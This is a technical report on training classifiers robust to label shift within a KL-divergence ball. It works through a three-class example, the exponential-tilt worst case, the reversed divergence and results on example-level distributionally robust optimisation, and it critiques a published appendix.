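# Robust training against shifts in the label distribution within a KL-divergence ball

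## Label shift and the worst-case label distribution: background

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between a classifier's training data and the data it later receives, while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. A classifier assigns an input x, such as an image, one label y from a fixed list. Almost every classifier makes more mistakes on some classes than on others, so its overall error rises when the hard classes become more common. One defence is to train against the worst mix of classes that might plausibly occur. Researchers define the plausible mixes as those within a chosen radius of the training mix, using a measure of how far apart two mixes are, here the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

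Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a clinic where a team trains a program in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training data come from the previous year's patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. The program flags about 0.1% of new patients for some months, then 5% in January. Since the program hasn't changed, the patients must differ from the earlier ones. If the only difference is the proportion who have pneumonia, and the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, this is label shift.

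In symbols, let p_tr be the distribution of inputs and labels in training and p_te the one at test time, which here includes ordinary use. Any such distribution splits into the share of each label, p(y), and the distribution of inputs within that label, p(x|y). Label shift lets p(y) change and holds p(x|y) fixed:

p_te(x, y) = p_te(y) p_tr(x|y)

The label distribution, also called the class prior, is the share of each class in a population. We write p_y for the share of class y in the training data and π_y for its share in some other population.

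### When the assumption is plausible

The usual argument for holding p(x|y) fixed is that the label causes the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. How people form a 7 carries no information about how often they write one, so a change in the frequency is no reason to expect a change in the shape. Diseases cause symptoms in the same way, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift the appropriate assumption for diagnosis for this reason. The better-known alternative, covariate shift, holds p(y|x) fixed instead and suits inputs that cause their labels. But p(y|x) changes in an epidemic, because a cough that is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month is much stronger evidence during an outbreak.

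Label shift can also come from sampling, even when the population has not changed. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* describes the case-control study, where researchers recruit half their subjects from people with a disease and half from people without it. If they select subjects only by diagnosis, only the class proportions differ from those in the population.

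Label shift requires that only the label distribution changes, which is a hard condition to meet in medicine. Most diseases vary in severity, and a population with less of a disease often has milder cases too, which are closer to the diagnostic threshold and easier to miss. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that detects 97% of infected patients in a hospital clinic but 72% in the general population. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between the prevalence of the disease and the test's accuracy on either sick or healthy people.

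A change of scanner also violates the label shift assumption, because it alters p(x|y) directly. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that simultaneous shifts of several kinds are "more common than not" in healthcare. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a milder failure, in which a disease becomes more common in some age groups than in others. The age distribution of sick patients then changes, and so does the distribution of their inputs if the inputs reflect age. The paper proposes assuming instead that the distribution of inputs is fixed given both illness and age.

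The standard examples of label shift therefore come from a field where the assumption is doubtful. The assumption holds exactly in experiments that create the shift by resampling or reweighting a test set class by class, but good results in those experiments are not evidence that a method will work in a hospital with new scanners.

### Why the error is a weighted sum

Let e_y be the per-class error, the share of class-y examples that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier's output depends on the true label only through the input. If the inputs within class y keep their distribution, the outputs do as well, and e_y is the same number before and after the shift. (Lipton and colleagues prove this as a lemma about predictions in general.) Averaging over classes gives the error in a population with label distribution π:

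error(π) = Σ_y π_y e_y

Suppose the clinic's program misses 30% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of patients without pneumonia. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.0003, or about 0.1% of patients, as in the story. Its overall error is 0.06%. In January it flags 5% of patients, which implies that about 7.1% have pneumonia, because 0.071 × 0.70 + 0.929 × 0.0003 is about 0.05. Its overall error is then 0.071 × 0.30 + 0.929 × 0.0003, or about 2.2%. This is 36 times the August error, even though the program's error rates on patients with and without pneumonia are the same in both months.

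The error of a fixed classifier is therefore linear in π. In the literature, an adversary picks the most damaging label distribution. The adversary needs to know only the error on each class, not the images or the classifier's internals. If any π is allowed, the adversary puts the whole population into the class with the highest e_y. In the example, this gives a clinic where everyone has pneumonia and the error is 30%. Few people need to prepare for such a clinic. The worst-case error also depends only on the hardest class, which matters when difficulty is very uneven. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one standard network errs on about 24% of images overall and about 80% in some classes. Limiting the distance between π and p keeps the adversary to less extreme populations.

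A practical weakness is that the e_y have to come from labelled examples held back from training, and a rare class has few of them. Ten thousand X-rays at 0.1% prevalence contain about ten pneumonia cases, so the 30% error rate would be based on about three missed cases.

### From ordinary training to a KL ball

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ over the n training examples,

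min_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ)

The loss is a substitute for the 0-1 error, the quantity of real interest, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A small change in θ usually doesn't change the number of mistakes, so the gradient of the 0-1 error is usually zero and can't guide training. Practitioners instead use a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label.

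The class with the higher loss can have the lower error. Suppose a classifier for two classes, A and B, gives the true label probability 0.99 on 90% of the examples in class A and 0.0001 on the rest. Its error on A is 10% and its mean cross-entropy is 0.93. On class B, it gives the true label probability 0.6 on 80% of the examples and 0.45 on the rest, so its error is 20% and its mean cross-entropy is 0.57. An adversary choosing the label distribution would put more weight on A to maximise the loss, but more on B to maximise the error. A method that trains on losses may therefore prepare for a different label distribution from the one that is worst when evaluated by error.

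Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, group the training examples by class, which turns the ERM objective into Σ_y p_y L_y(θ), where L_y(θ) is the mean loss on class y. The training shares p_y act as weights there, whether or not anybody meant them to. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) swaps the single distribution for a set of distributions and minimises the largest expected loss over the set. With a KL ball of radius r as the set, the objective becomes

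min_θ max_π Σ_y π_y L_y(θ), subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ r

where KL(π‖p) = Σ_y π_y ln(π_y / p_y)

Natural logarithms make the unit the nat. The divergence is zero when π equals p and grows as π moves weight onto classes that were rare in training. The clinic's move from 0.1% to 7.1% pneumonia measures 0.24 nats. A population with pneumonia in half its members lies 2.8 nats from the training one, and a population with nothing else lies ln 1000, or 6.9, nats away. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(p‖π) for the clinic's move is only 0.07. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print is, read literally, this reversed one, but their update rule for π follows from KL(π‖p).)

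Training with a radius of zero is the same as ERM, and training with an unlimited radius considers only the worst class. In between, the adversary shifts weight towards the harder classes as far as the radius allows. The evaluation radius τ can differ from the training radius r.

Zhang and colleagues chose KL over other divergences because it gives the adversary's update in closed form. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes a KL ball as reweighting what the reference data already contain. If a class never occurred in training, p_y is zero and any π that gives that class positive probability is infinitely far away, so a KL ball of any radius excludes shifts that introduce a new class, such as a new disease.

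Computing the loss under a different π takes no new data. The importance-weighting identity gets it from the old examples:

Σ_y π_y L_y(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i w(y_i) ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ), with w(y) = π_y / p_y

Class y has n p_y training examples, each with weight π_y / p_y, so together they contribute π_y times their mean loss to the average, as they should. For the clinic's January population, each pneumonia X-ray counts 71 times and each other X-ray 0.93 times. With weights that large, the average depends heavily on a few images. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, add that retraining with such weights may be problematic for overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. A network that can bring every loss close to zero can do so under any positive weights, and once the losses are that small, the weights have little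 effect.

### Known, estimated or guarded against

If the new class shares π are known, the simplest remedy for a shift is to leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs. Saerens and colleagues multiply the probability for each class by π_y / p_y and rescale the results to sum to one. If the August program gives an X-ray a 10% chance of pneumonia, correcting for the January shares raises it to 89%. In a test on artificial data, they trained a network on two equally common classes and tested it on a set in which one class made up 10% of examples. The network labelled 90.1% of the test examples correctly before correction and 94.0% after correction with the true shares. When the new shares are unknown, people often assume they are equal and minimise the balanced error, which is the unweighted average of the e_y.

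If π is unknown but unlabelled test data are available, one can estimate it, as in the step from "5% flagged" to "7.1% ill". In general, one measures on labelled data how often each true class receives each prediction (the confusion matrix), counts the predictions on the test data, and solves a set of linear equations for π. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true π under label shift if the matrix is invertible and every class in the test data also occurred in training.

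Saerens and colleagues proposed using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm instead. It starts with the class shares in the training data, uses them to correct the classifier's outputs on the new data, averages the corrected probabilities to get new shares, and repeats. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated it at 14.7% and the confusion matrix at 18.1%, though accuracy after correction hardly differed (93.6% against 93.1%). Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage to information that the confusion matrix discards.

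EM requires a calibrated classifier, meaning that among inputs with a given set of predicted class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Neural networks are often not calibrated, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) adds a calibration step before EM. Given an estimate of π, one either corrects the classifier's outputs or retrains it with importance weights. A poor initial classifier biases the estimate, so *One-step Label Shift Adaptation via Robust Weight Estimation* (2025) learns the weights and the classifier together. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes an estimator that did better than EM on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

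These methods need a sample from the place of use, and the sample has to resemble the population that comes next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera in a self-driving car, where the proportions of pedestrians and vehicles change continuously as the car crosses a city. They also object to retraining for each new environment, which is a strong objection to importance weighting but a much weaker one to output correction, which needs only one multiplication per class. In the car example, it is harder to determine π for the next street than to apply the correction.

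Training a single classifier against every π in a ball requires no such knowledge, and the same classifier can be used in every city. The idea predates deep learning. Saerens and colleagues mention a min-max criterion, which avoids estimating the class prior by treating the least favourable one as true. The KL ball gives a milder version by restricting the prior to a neighbourhood of p. However, a classifier fitted to the worst π in the ball is generally not the best one for the π that occurs in deployment, and it may do worse than plain ERM if there is no shift. Someone also has to choose r before deployment, without test data from which to estimate the size of the shift.

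## The worst label distribution at each radius, in a three-class example

Take a classifier for three classes, A, B and C, each of which supplies a third of the training data. It gets 10% of class A wrong, 20% of B and 40% of C. Its error on the training mix is the average, 23.3%, and its error on a population made up only of C would be 40%. A KL ball around the training distribution contains populations between these extremes, and the adversary looks for the one with the highest error:

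max_π Σ_y π_y e_y, subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ r and Σ_y π_y = 1

The classifier is fixed, so the three errors e_y are known and only π varies. The numbers in this example, and any below without a named source, were calculated from the formulas for this report.

### The exponential tilt

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each constraint with a charge for breaking it. Let λ be the charge per nat of divergence, and ν the charge attached to the requirement that the shares sum to one. The adversary then maximises

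Σ_y π_y e_y − λ(Σ_y π_y ln(π_y / p_y) − r) − ν(Σ_y π_y − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π_y is zero:

e_y − λ(ln(π_y / p_y) + 1) − ν = 0

So ln(π_y / p_y) equals e_y / λ plus a constant that is the same for every class. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the shares sum to one, gives

π_y = p_y exp(e_y / λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_k p_k exp(e_k / λ)

This exponential tilt multiplies the training share of each class by a factor that grows exponentially with the class's error. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same formula for general distributions, and *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) describes it as the familiar Gibbs representation of the worst-case prior. Only differences in error affect π, so adding five points to every e_y leaves it unchanged. At λ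 = 0.1, the 20-point gap in error between B and C makes C's factor exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, times B's.

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. To see that the tilt really is the maximum, write q for the tilt at a given λ. Substituting its formula into KL(π‖q) and rearranging gives, for every π that puts no weight on classes absent from p,

Σ_y π_y e_y = λ KL(π‖p) + λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖q)

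Inside the ball, the first term on the right is at most λr. The last term is never positive, because a divergence is never negative. So no label distribution in the ball has an error above λr + λ ln Z. Only the tilt can reach that bound, and only if its divergence from p is exactly r. The tilt with divergence r is therefore the unique maximiser. (The inequality is a case of the Donsker-Varadhan formula for the KL divergence, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, states and proves.)

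### The dual, and the search for λ

The bound holds for every positive λ, so the tightest version comes from minimising over λ. The minimum equals the worst-case error:

max over the ball of Σ_y π_y e_y = min over λ of { λr + λ ln Σ_y p_y exp(e_y / λ) }

The right-hand side is called the dual problem. Hu and Hong prove the equality for any loss whose upper tail is not too heavy, which is always the case with a finite number of classes. The second term is also used on its own as a training objective in machine learning. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024) call it the tilted loss in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*.

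The dual has one unknown, λ, regardless of the number of classes. At r = 0.574, it gives 37.5% for λ = 0.05, 36.5% for λ = 0.1 and 38.8% for λ = 0.2, with the minimum at λ = 0.1. The two higher values are still valid upper bounds on the error, so stopping the search too early overstates the worst case.

One can also search for λ directly, adjusting it until the tilt's divergence from p equals r. This works because the divergence falls as λ grows. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, writes β for 1/λ and shows that the derivative of the divergence with respect to β is β times the variance of the errors under the tilt. This derivative is positive unless every class has the same error, so each radius has a single λ, up to the radius at which the tilt puts all its weight on the worst class.

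Suppose the target is r = 0.5. The tilt has a divergence of 0.574 at λ = 0.1 and 0.193 at λ = 0.2, so the answer lies between them. The midpoint, 0.15, gives 0.318, which is too small, so λ is below 0.15. The next two midpoints, 0.125 and 0.1125, give 0.424 and 0.493. The search converges to about λ = 0.111, where the error is 35.7%. Twenty halvings shrink the initial range by a factor of a million, and each takes one pass over the classes. For very small λ the exponentials overflow (an error of 80% at λ = 0.001 means computing exp(800)), so a program should first subtract the largest error from every class's error, which doesn't change the tilt.

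### From the average error to the worst class

| Radius r | λ | Shares of A, B and C | Worst-case error | Small-radius approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.284, 0.318, 0.398 | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.140, 0.231, 0.629 | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.002, 0.018, 0.980 | 39.6% | 40.9% |
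| 1.10 (ln 3) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 40.0% | 41.8% |

Beyond ln 3 the worst case stays at 40%, because the whole population is already in C. (Researchers who work with accuracy instead of error call its lowest value within divergence δ of a reference distribution the δ-worst accuracy.)

As the radius grows, a class gains weight while its error is above the current worst-case error. Class B's error starts below the average, so it loses weight from the beginning. If its error were 30% instead of 20%, the average would be 26.7%, and B would gain weight until the worst-case error passed 30%, then lose it. The adversary may therefore give extra weight to a group of fairly hard classes at a moderate radius but little weight to them at a larger one.

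The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the worst-case error rises with r. Even a small radius raises this error noticeably. The first 0.01 nats adds 1.8 percentage points, and the next 0.01 adds about 0.7. At r = 0.57, where λ is 0.1, another 0.01 nats adds 0.1 points.

The last column of the table comes from the dual. When r is small, λ is large, and λ ln Σ_y p_y exp(e_y / λ) is close to the mean error plus the variance of the errors divided by 2λ. Here "mean" and "variance" both weight the classes by p. The dual objective becomes

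λr + mean + variance / (2λ)

which is smallest at λ = √(variance / 2r). Substituting this value gives

worst-case error ≈ mean + √(2r · variance)

In the example, the variance of the errors across classes is 0.0156. At r = 0.01 the formula gives 23.3% plus √(0.02 × 0.0156), or 25.1%. Under this approximation, quadrupling the radius doubles the increase in error. A classifier's vulnerability to small shifts depends on how much its errors vary across classes, not on the highest error alone. If a classifier has the same error on every class, no shift in the label distribution changes its overall error.

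Lam also gives the next term, which is r times the third central moment of the errors (the average cubed deviation from the mean) divided by three times the variance. In the example, it is 0.016r. Adding it makes the approximation more accurate at r = 0.01 but less accurate at r = 0.19, where the result becomes 31.4% against a true 31.2%. The simpler formula happens to do well here up to about r = 0.6, after which it exceeds 40%, the highest error any shift can cause.

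### When all the weight reaches one class

A population made up only of class y has divergence ln(1/p_y) from the training distribution, because the sum in KL(π‖p) has a single non-zero term. So the adversary can put everything on the worst class y* as soon as

r ≥ ln(1/p_y*)

With balanced classes, the radius at which the worst label distribution puts all its weight on the worst class is ln L nats, where L is the number of classes. That is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. With unbalanced classes, the radius depends on how common the worst class was in training. If that class made up half the training data, the radius would be only 0.69 nats, a tenth of the radius for pneumonia at the clinic.

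The dual gives the same threshold, ln(1/p_y*). For very small λ, its objective is close to e_y* + λ(r − ln(1/p_y*)). If r is above the threshold, any positive λ makes this larger, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and equals the error on the worst class.

If several classes tie for the highest error, their combined training share replaces p_y* in the formula, as Hu and Hong show. Suppose A has an error of 10% and both B and C have 40%. B and C together make up two thirds of the training data, so the worst-case error reaches 40% at a radius of ln(3/2), or 0.41 nats, instead of 1.10. At that radius the worst-case distribution is half B and half C, in proportion to their training shares. At larger radii, other splits between B and C also fit inside the ball and give the same 40% error, so the worst-case distribution is no longer unique.

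The ball contains only label distributions over the training classes, so a classifier could get every example of a new class wrong without changing its worst-case error.

In practice the errors e_y are estimates, and estimation error affects the worst case more than the average. The worst-case error is a maximum of weighted sums of the e_y, so an adversary using noisy estimates tends to give extra weight to classes that look hard by chance. If the estimates are unbiased, the worst-case error computed from them is on average at least as high as the true one, and usually higher.

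### What a radius means

A divergence in nats is hard to picture. With balanced training data, one can translate it into an effective number of classes:

L · exp(−KL(π‖p))

If π spreads the population evenly over k of the L classes, the divergence is ln(L/k) and the formula gives an effective number of exactly k classes. For uneven distributions it gives the exponential of the entropy, which need not be a whole number. In the three-class example, the effective number falls from 3 to 2.97 at a radius of r = 0.01, 2.47 at 0.19, 1.69 at 0.57 and 1.11 at 0.99. With 1,000 balanced classes, it is 905 at a radius of 0.1, 368 at 1 and 50 at 3.

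A similar translation works for unbalanced data. Removing some classes and leaving the others in their original proportions gives a population ln(1/s) nats away from the training population, where s is the remaining classes' combined share of the training data. A ball of radius r therefore contains every such population whose classes together make up at least exp(−r) of the training data, which is 90% at r = 0.1, 37% at r = 1 and 5% at r = 3. Hu and Hong reach the same conversion differently, by showing that a constraint on the expected loss that must hold throughout a ball of radius r is identical to a standard conservative approximation of a constraint that may fail with probability exp(−r). They still list the lack of practical guidelines for choosing the radius among the limitations of KL balls.

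Sampling error sets a natural lower end to the range of radii. Even without any shift, the class shares in a finite training set differ a little from those in the population. Yan and colleagues cite the standard result that 2n times the divergence between the two approaches a chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of examples. For three classes and 1,000 examples, a radius of 0.003 covers this sampling error 95% of the time. Radii of 0.1 or 1 are much larger, so they only make sense as allowances for a real change in the population.

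### Reversing the divergence

The ball KL(p‖π) ≤ r contains different label distributions from the ball KL(π‖p) ≤ r. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, 2010) uses the second kind of ball for an agent that has estimated the probabilities of moving between states. To encourage exploration, the agent assumes the most favourable probabilities in a ball around its estimates. An adversary limited to the second kind of ball does the same calculation with errors in place of rewards.

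The Lagrangian now contains Σ_y p_y ln(p_y / π_y). With c as the multiplier for the radius and μ as the one for the sum of the shares, the zero-derivative condition is e_y + c p_y / π_y − μ = 0, and so

π_y = p_y c / (μ − e_y)

Here μ must be larger than every e_y, and c makes the shares sum to one. As μ falls towards the highest error, the denominator for the worst class approaches zero and its share approaches one. Finding μ is again a one-dimensional search, in which one solves

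Σ_y p_y ln(μ − e_y) + ln Σ_y p_y / (μ − e_y) = r

The left-hand side is convex and decreasing in μ, and Filippi and colleagues report that Newton's method needs only a few steps.

With the reversed ball, the worst label distribution never puts the whole population in one class. As the share π_y of a class seen in training approaches zero, p_y ln(p_y / π_y) grows without limit, so every such class keeps some weight at any finite radius. In the three-class example, the reversed ball of radius ln 3 puts 92% of the population in C and gives an error of 38.1%, compared with 100% and 40% for the ordinary ball. At r = 0.01 both balls give an error of 25.1%, because the two divergences have the same small-radius approximation.

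When the hard class is rare, the reversed ball can allow a much larger shift than the ordinary one. At the radius where the ordinary ball lets pneumonia at the clinic reach its January level of about 7%, the reversed ball lets it reach about 22%. With 1,000 balanced classes and a radius of 1, the ordinary ball allows at most 22% of the population in one class, and the reversed ball allows 64%. The difference arises because the ordinary ball's KL(π‖p) heavily penalises any class that becomes many times more common than in training, whereas the reversed ball's KL(p‖π) mainly penalises classes that nearly disappear.

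Unlike the original ball, the reversed ball also includes populations with classes that never occurred in training, because a class with p_y = 0 adds nothing to KL(p‖π), whatever its share in π. Suppose a fourth class appears and the classifier misclassifies every example of it. Under the procedure of Filippi and colleagues, the adversary gives the new class no weight at r = 0.01, because at so small a radius it can raise the loss more by shifting weight among the three known classes. At r = 0.1 it gives the new class 8%.

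*Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls the reversed ball a likelihood set, meaning the set of label distributions under which the observed training labels would be reasonably probable. If π lies on its boundary, the n training labels are exp(−nr) times as likely under π as under p. This set suits someone who is unsure which population the training sample came from. Label shift concerns a later population that did not produce the training labels, so the likelihood argument is not a reason to prefer the reversed direction there.

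Under KL(π‖p), the corner of the set of label distributions for class y is only ln(1/p_y) away from p. Zhang and colleagues write that the boundary of this set is infinitely far from any interior point, which is true for KL(p‖π), the divergence they print, but not for KL(π‖p), the one they use in their proofs.

The difference may affect how to read their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They describe the worst-case distribution at a divergence of 1 as "highly concentrated on only a few hard labels". At that radius in the ordinary direction, ten classes can hold at most 36% of the population, and the effective number of classes is 368. In the reversed direction, ten classes could hold 65%, which fits the description better. But "a few" might also loosely describe a plot with some tall peaks and a long tail, so this does not settle which divergence they computed.

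### A published counterexample to the tilt

In Appendix D of their paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the solution to the constrained problem is generally not an exponential tilt, which they call a Boltzmann distribution. They use three balanced classes with losses of 1, 2 and 4 and a radius of 0.01. These losses are ten times the errors in the example above, so the tilt at each radius is the same and λ is ten times larger.

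For any tilt, ln(π_y / p_y) is a straight-line function of the loss. With balanced classes a, b and c, this means that

(ln π_a − ln π_c) / (ln π_b − ln π_c) = (1 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 1.5

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with a convex optimiser and obtained shares of 0.283, 0.322 and 0.395, with a reported ratio of 1.64. They conclude that the optimum is not a tilt. Earlier work had found a tilt with the optimal expected loss. Zhang and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that different distributions can have the same expected loss.

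The following new calculation is not from the paper. It checks the paper's point against the optimum in each direction of the KL divergence.

| Label distribution | Shares | KL(π‖p) | Expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Zhang and colleagues | 0.283, 0.322, 0.395 | 0.0096 | 2.507 | 1.64 |
| Exponential tilt at r = 0.01 | 0.284, 0.318, 0.398 | 0.0100 | 2.511 | 1.50 |
| Optimum for KL(p‖π) ≤ 0.01 | 0.286, 0.315, 0.399 | 0.0102 | 2.512 | 1.42 |

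The tilt lies in the ball and has a higher expected loss than the reported point, so the reported point is not the optimum. Rounding to three decimals can't explain the difference of 0.004, since it could account for at most 0.0015. Reversing the direction of the divergence by mistake doesn't explain it either, because the reversed problem has a ratio below 1.5 and the reported ratio is above 1.5.

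The identity used earlier to prove that the tilt is optimal also divides the shortfall into two parts. About nine tenths comes from the unused radius, since the reported point has a KL divergence of only 0.0096 nats, and the rest comes from the point not being a tilt. An optimiser that stopped slightly too early would produce this pattern, but the appendix doesn't give the settings needed to confirm it. The expected loss changes very little near the optimum, so a point can be almost optimal and still have a visibly different ratio.

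Their reconciliation with the earlier work fails for a related reason. Two different distributions can't both be optimal in this problem, although they can have the same expected loss. If both were optimal, their midpoint would have the same expected loss and, because the KL divergence is strictly convex, a divergence below r. The adversary could then increase the expected loss by moving more weight to the class with a loss of 4 while staying within the ball, so the original two would not have been optimal.

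Fixing a radius still differs from fixing the penalty λ, even though both lead to a tilt. With errors of 10%, 20% and 40%, a λ of 0.1 corresponds to a radius of 0.57. If training brings the error on C down to 30%, the same λ corresponds to a radius of 0.27. A method that aims at a fixed radius therefore has to keep adjusting λ as the classifier improves. AdvShift, the training algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, also reweights classes by an exponential of their loss. They derive its update rule without using the counterexample, so the mistake in the appendix does not undermine the algorithm.

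## A ball around examples: why robust training can return the ordinary classifier

In the label ball, the adversary can change how common each class is but not the mix of examples within a class. An older form of DRO lets the adversary reweight individual examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, credit this form to Bagnell (2005) and to Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013). They prove that, in classification, it tends to return the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

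The ball now surrounds the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The adversary gives training example i a weight w_i, and the learner solves

min_θ max_w (1/n) Σ_i w_i ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ), subject to (1/n) Σ_i w_i ln w_i ≤ r

where the weights are non-negative and average 1. The left-hand side of the constraint is the KL divergence of the reweighted data from the original data. Replacing w ln w with another convex function f that has f(1) = 0 gives another f-divergence. For example, (w − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence.

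A ball around examples is attractive because nobody has to name the groups at risk. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention speech recognisers that do badly on minority accents, which a dataset may not record. The exp(−r) rule for classes applies to examples too, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on every subgroup, identified or not, that makes up at least exp(−r) of the training data. For a family of f-divergences that excludes KL, Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case loss depends only on losses above a threshold, so minimising it improves the model on its hardest examples. In their experiments, this often made average performance moderately worse.

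Namkoong and Duchi's 2016 work uses a similar ball, but Hu and colleagues point out that its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the ball covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. The results below are for a fixed radius, which is meant to cover a real shift.

### Why only the average error matters

Suppose the loss is the 0-1 error, and a classifier gets a share e of the examples wrong. The adversary gains nothing by giving two misclassified examples different weights. Replacing both weights with their average leaves the weighted error unchanged and can't increase the divergence, because w ln w is convex. The same is true of two correctly classified examples. So some worst-case population gives all misclassified examples one weight and all correctly classified examples another.

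Let q be the share of mistakes in that population. The two weights are q/e and (1 − q)/(1 − e). The adversary uses the whole radius, so q is the solution above e of

q ln(q/e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)) = r

With e = 10% and r = 0.1, the worst-case error q is about 25.7%. Each mistake gets a weight of 2.57 and each correct answer a weight of 0.83. The equation depends on the classifier only through e, so every classifier with a 10% error has a worst case of 25.7%, whichever examples it gets wrong.

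Differentiating the equation shows how q changes with e:

dq/de = (q − e) / (e(1 − e) ln[q(1 − e) / (e(1 − q))])

This is positive because q is larger than e. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

The one exception is a radius of ln(1/e) or more, where the adversary can remove every correct answer and the worst-case error is 100%. If 10% of the training speakers have a certain accent, the radius must be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to cover a population in which everyone has it. At that radius, every classifier with an error of 10% or more has a worst-case error of 100%.

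Hu and colleagues prove the general version in their Theorem 1, which covers the 0-1 loss, any f-divergence and any type of model, on the full distribution or on a finite sample. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, ranking classifiers by it gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error. Somebody who tunes a regularisation setting on the worst-case 0-1 error will therefore choose the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

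### Two classifiers with the same average error

The classifier from the three-class example has errors of 10%, 20% and 40%. Its average error is 23.3%, the same as that of a classifier that errs on 23.3% of every class.

| Radius r | Example ball, either classifier | Label ball, errors of 10%, 20% and 40% | Label ball, 23.3% on every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.5% | 25.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 29.0% | 23.3% |
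| 0.5 | 70.6% | 35.7% | 23.3% |

The even and uneven classifiers have the same worst-case error in the example ball at every radius, but in the label ball the even one has a lower worst-case error at every radius above zero. Two classifiers can even rank in opposite orders under the two balls. At r = 0.1, a third classifier that errs on 24% of every class has a worst-case error of 44.5% in the example ball, slightly higher than the uneven classifier's 43.7%. In the label ball its worst-case error is 24%, five points lower than the uneven classifier's.

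The example ball gives higher errors because it contains the whole label ball of the same radius and many other distributions. Its adversary can make misclassified images of class C more common without adding correctly classified ones. The 43.7% error therefore comes from a population that label shift can't produce.

### Training on a smooth loss

Theorem 1 is about the 0-1 error. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for surrogate losses, the smooth substitutes that guide training.

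Under the conditions of their Theorem 2, robust training gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For some divergences, this holds only on inputs to which the adversary gives weight. The theorem assumes that the classifier can be any function, that the true distribution is known and that f is differentiable. The loss must treat the classes alike and be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it under the first two assumptions gives the most accurate classifier possible. Cross-entropy meets both requirements.

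The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 60% of the images with a certain appearance show cats and 40% show dogs, and the robust classifier answers "dog". That answer makes sense only if the adversary has given the dogs enough extra weight to outweigh the cats. But a classifier that answers "dog" has a higher loss on the cats, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving weight back to them. The weights that would justify "dog" are therefore never the ones that maximize the loss.

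Theorem 3 covers finite data and restricted models, including deep networks, when the classifier has a single output score, as in two-class problems. At a solution of the robust problem, the adversary's weight on an example is a non-decreasing function of its loss. Building this weight into the loss gives a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The robust solution is also a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training with this steeper loss.

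With KL, the weights are an exponential tilt, proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), and the steeper loss is proportional to the same quantity. For the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score for the correct class, a radius that gives λ = 1 makes the steeper loss proportional to 1 + exp(−m). This is the exponential loss plus a constant, so robust training with the logistic loss becomes ordinary training with the exponential loss.

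The steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers. At λ = 1, an example whose label gets a probability of 1% weighs 90 times as much as one whose label gets 90%. If the first example is mislabelled, training will push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

Two calibrated losses are sure to give the same predictions only when the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier. A linear model usually isn't flexible enough, so robust training can change its predictions. Theorem 3 gives no reason to expect the new predictions to be more robust, but it doesn't rule that out.

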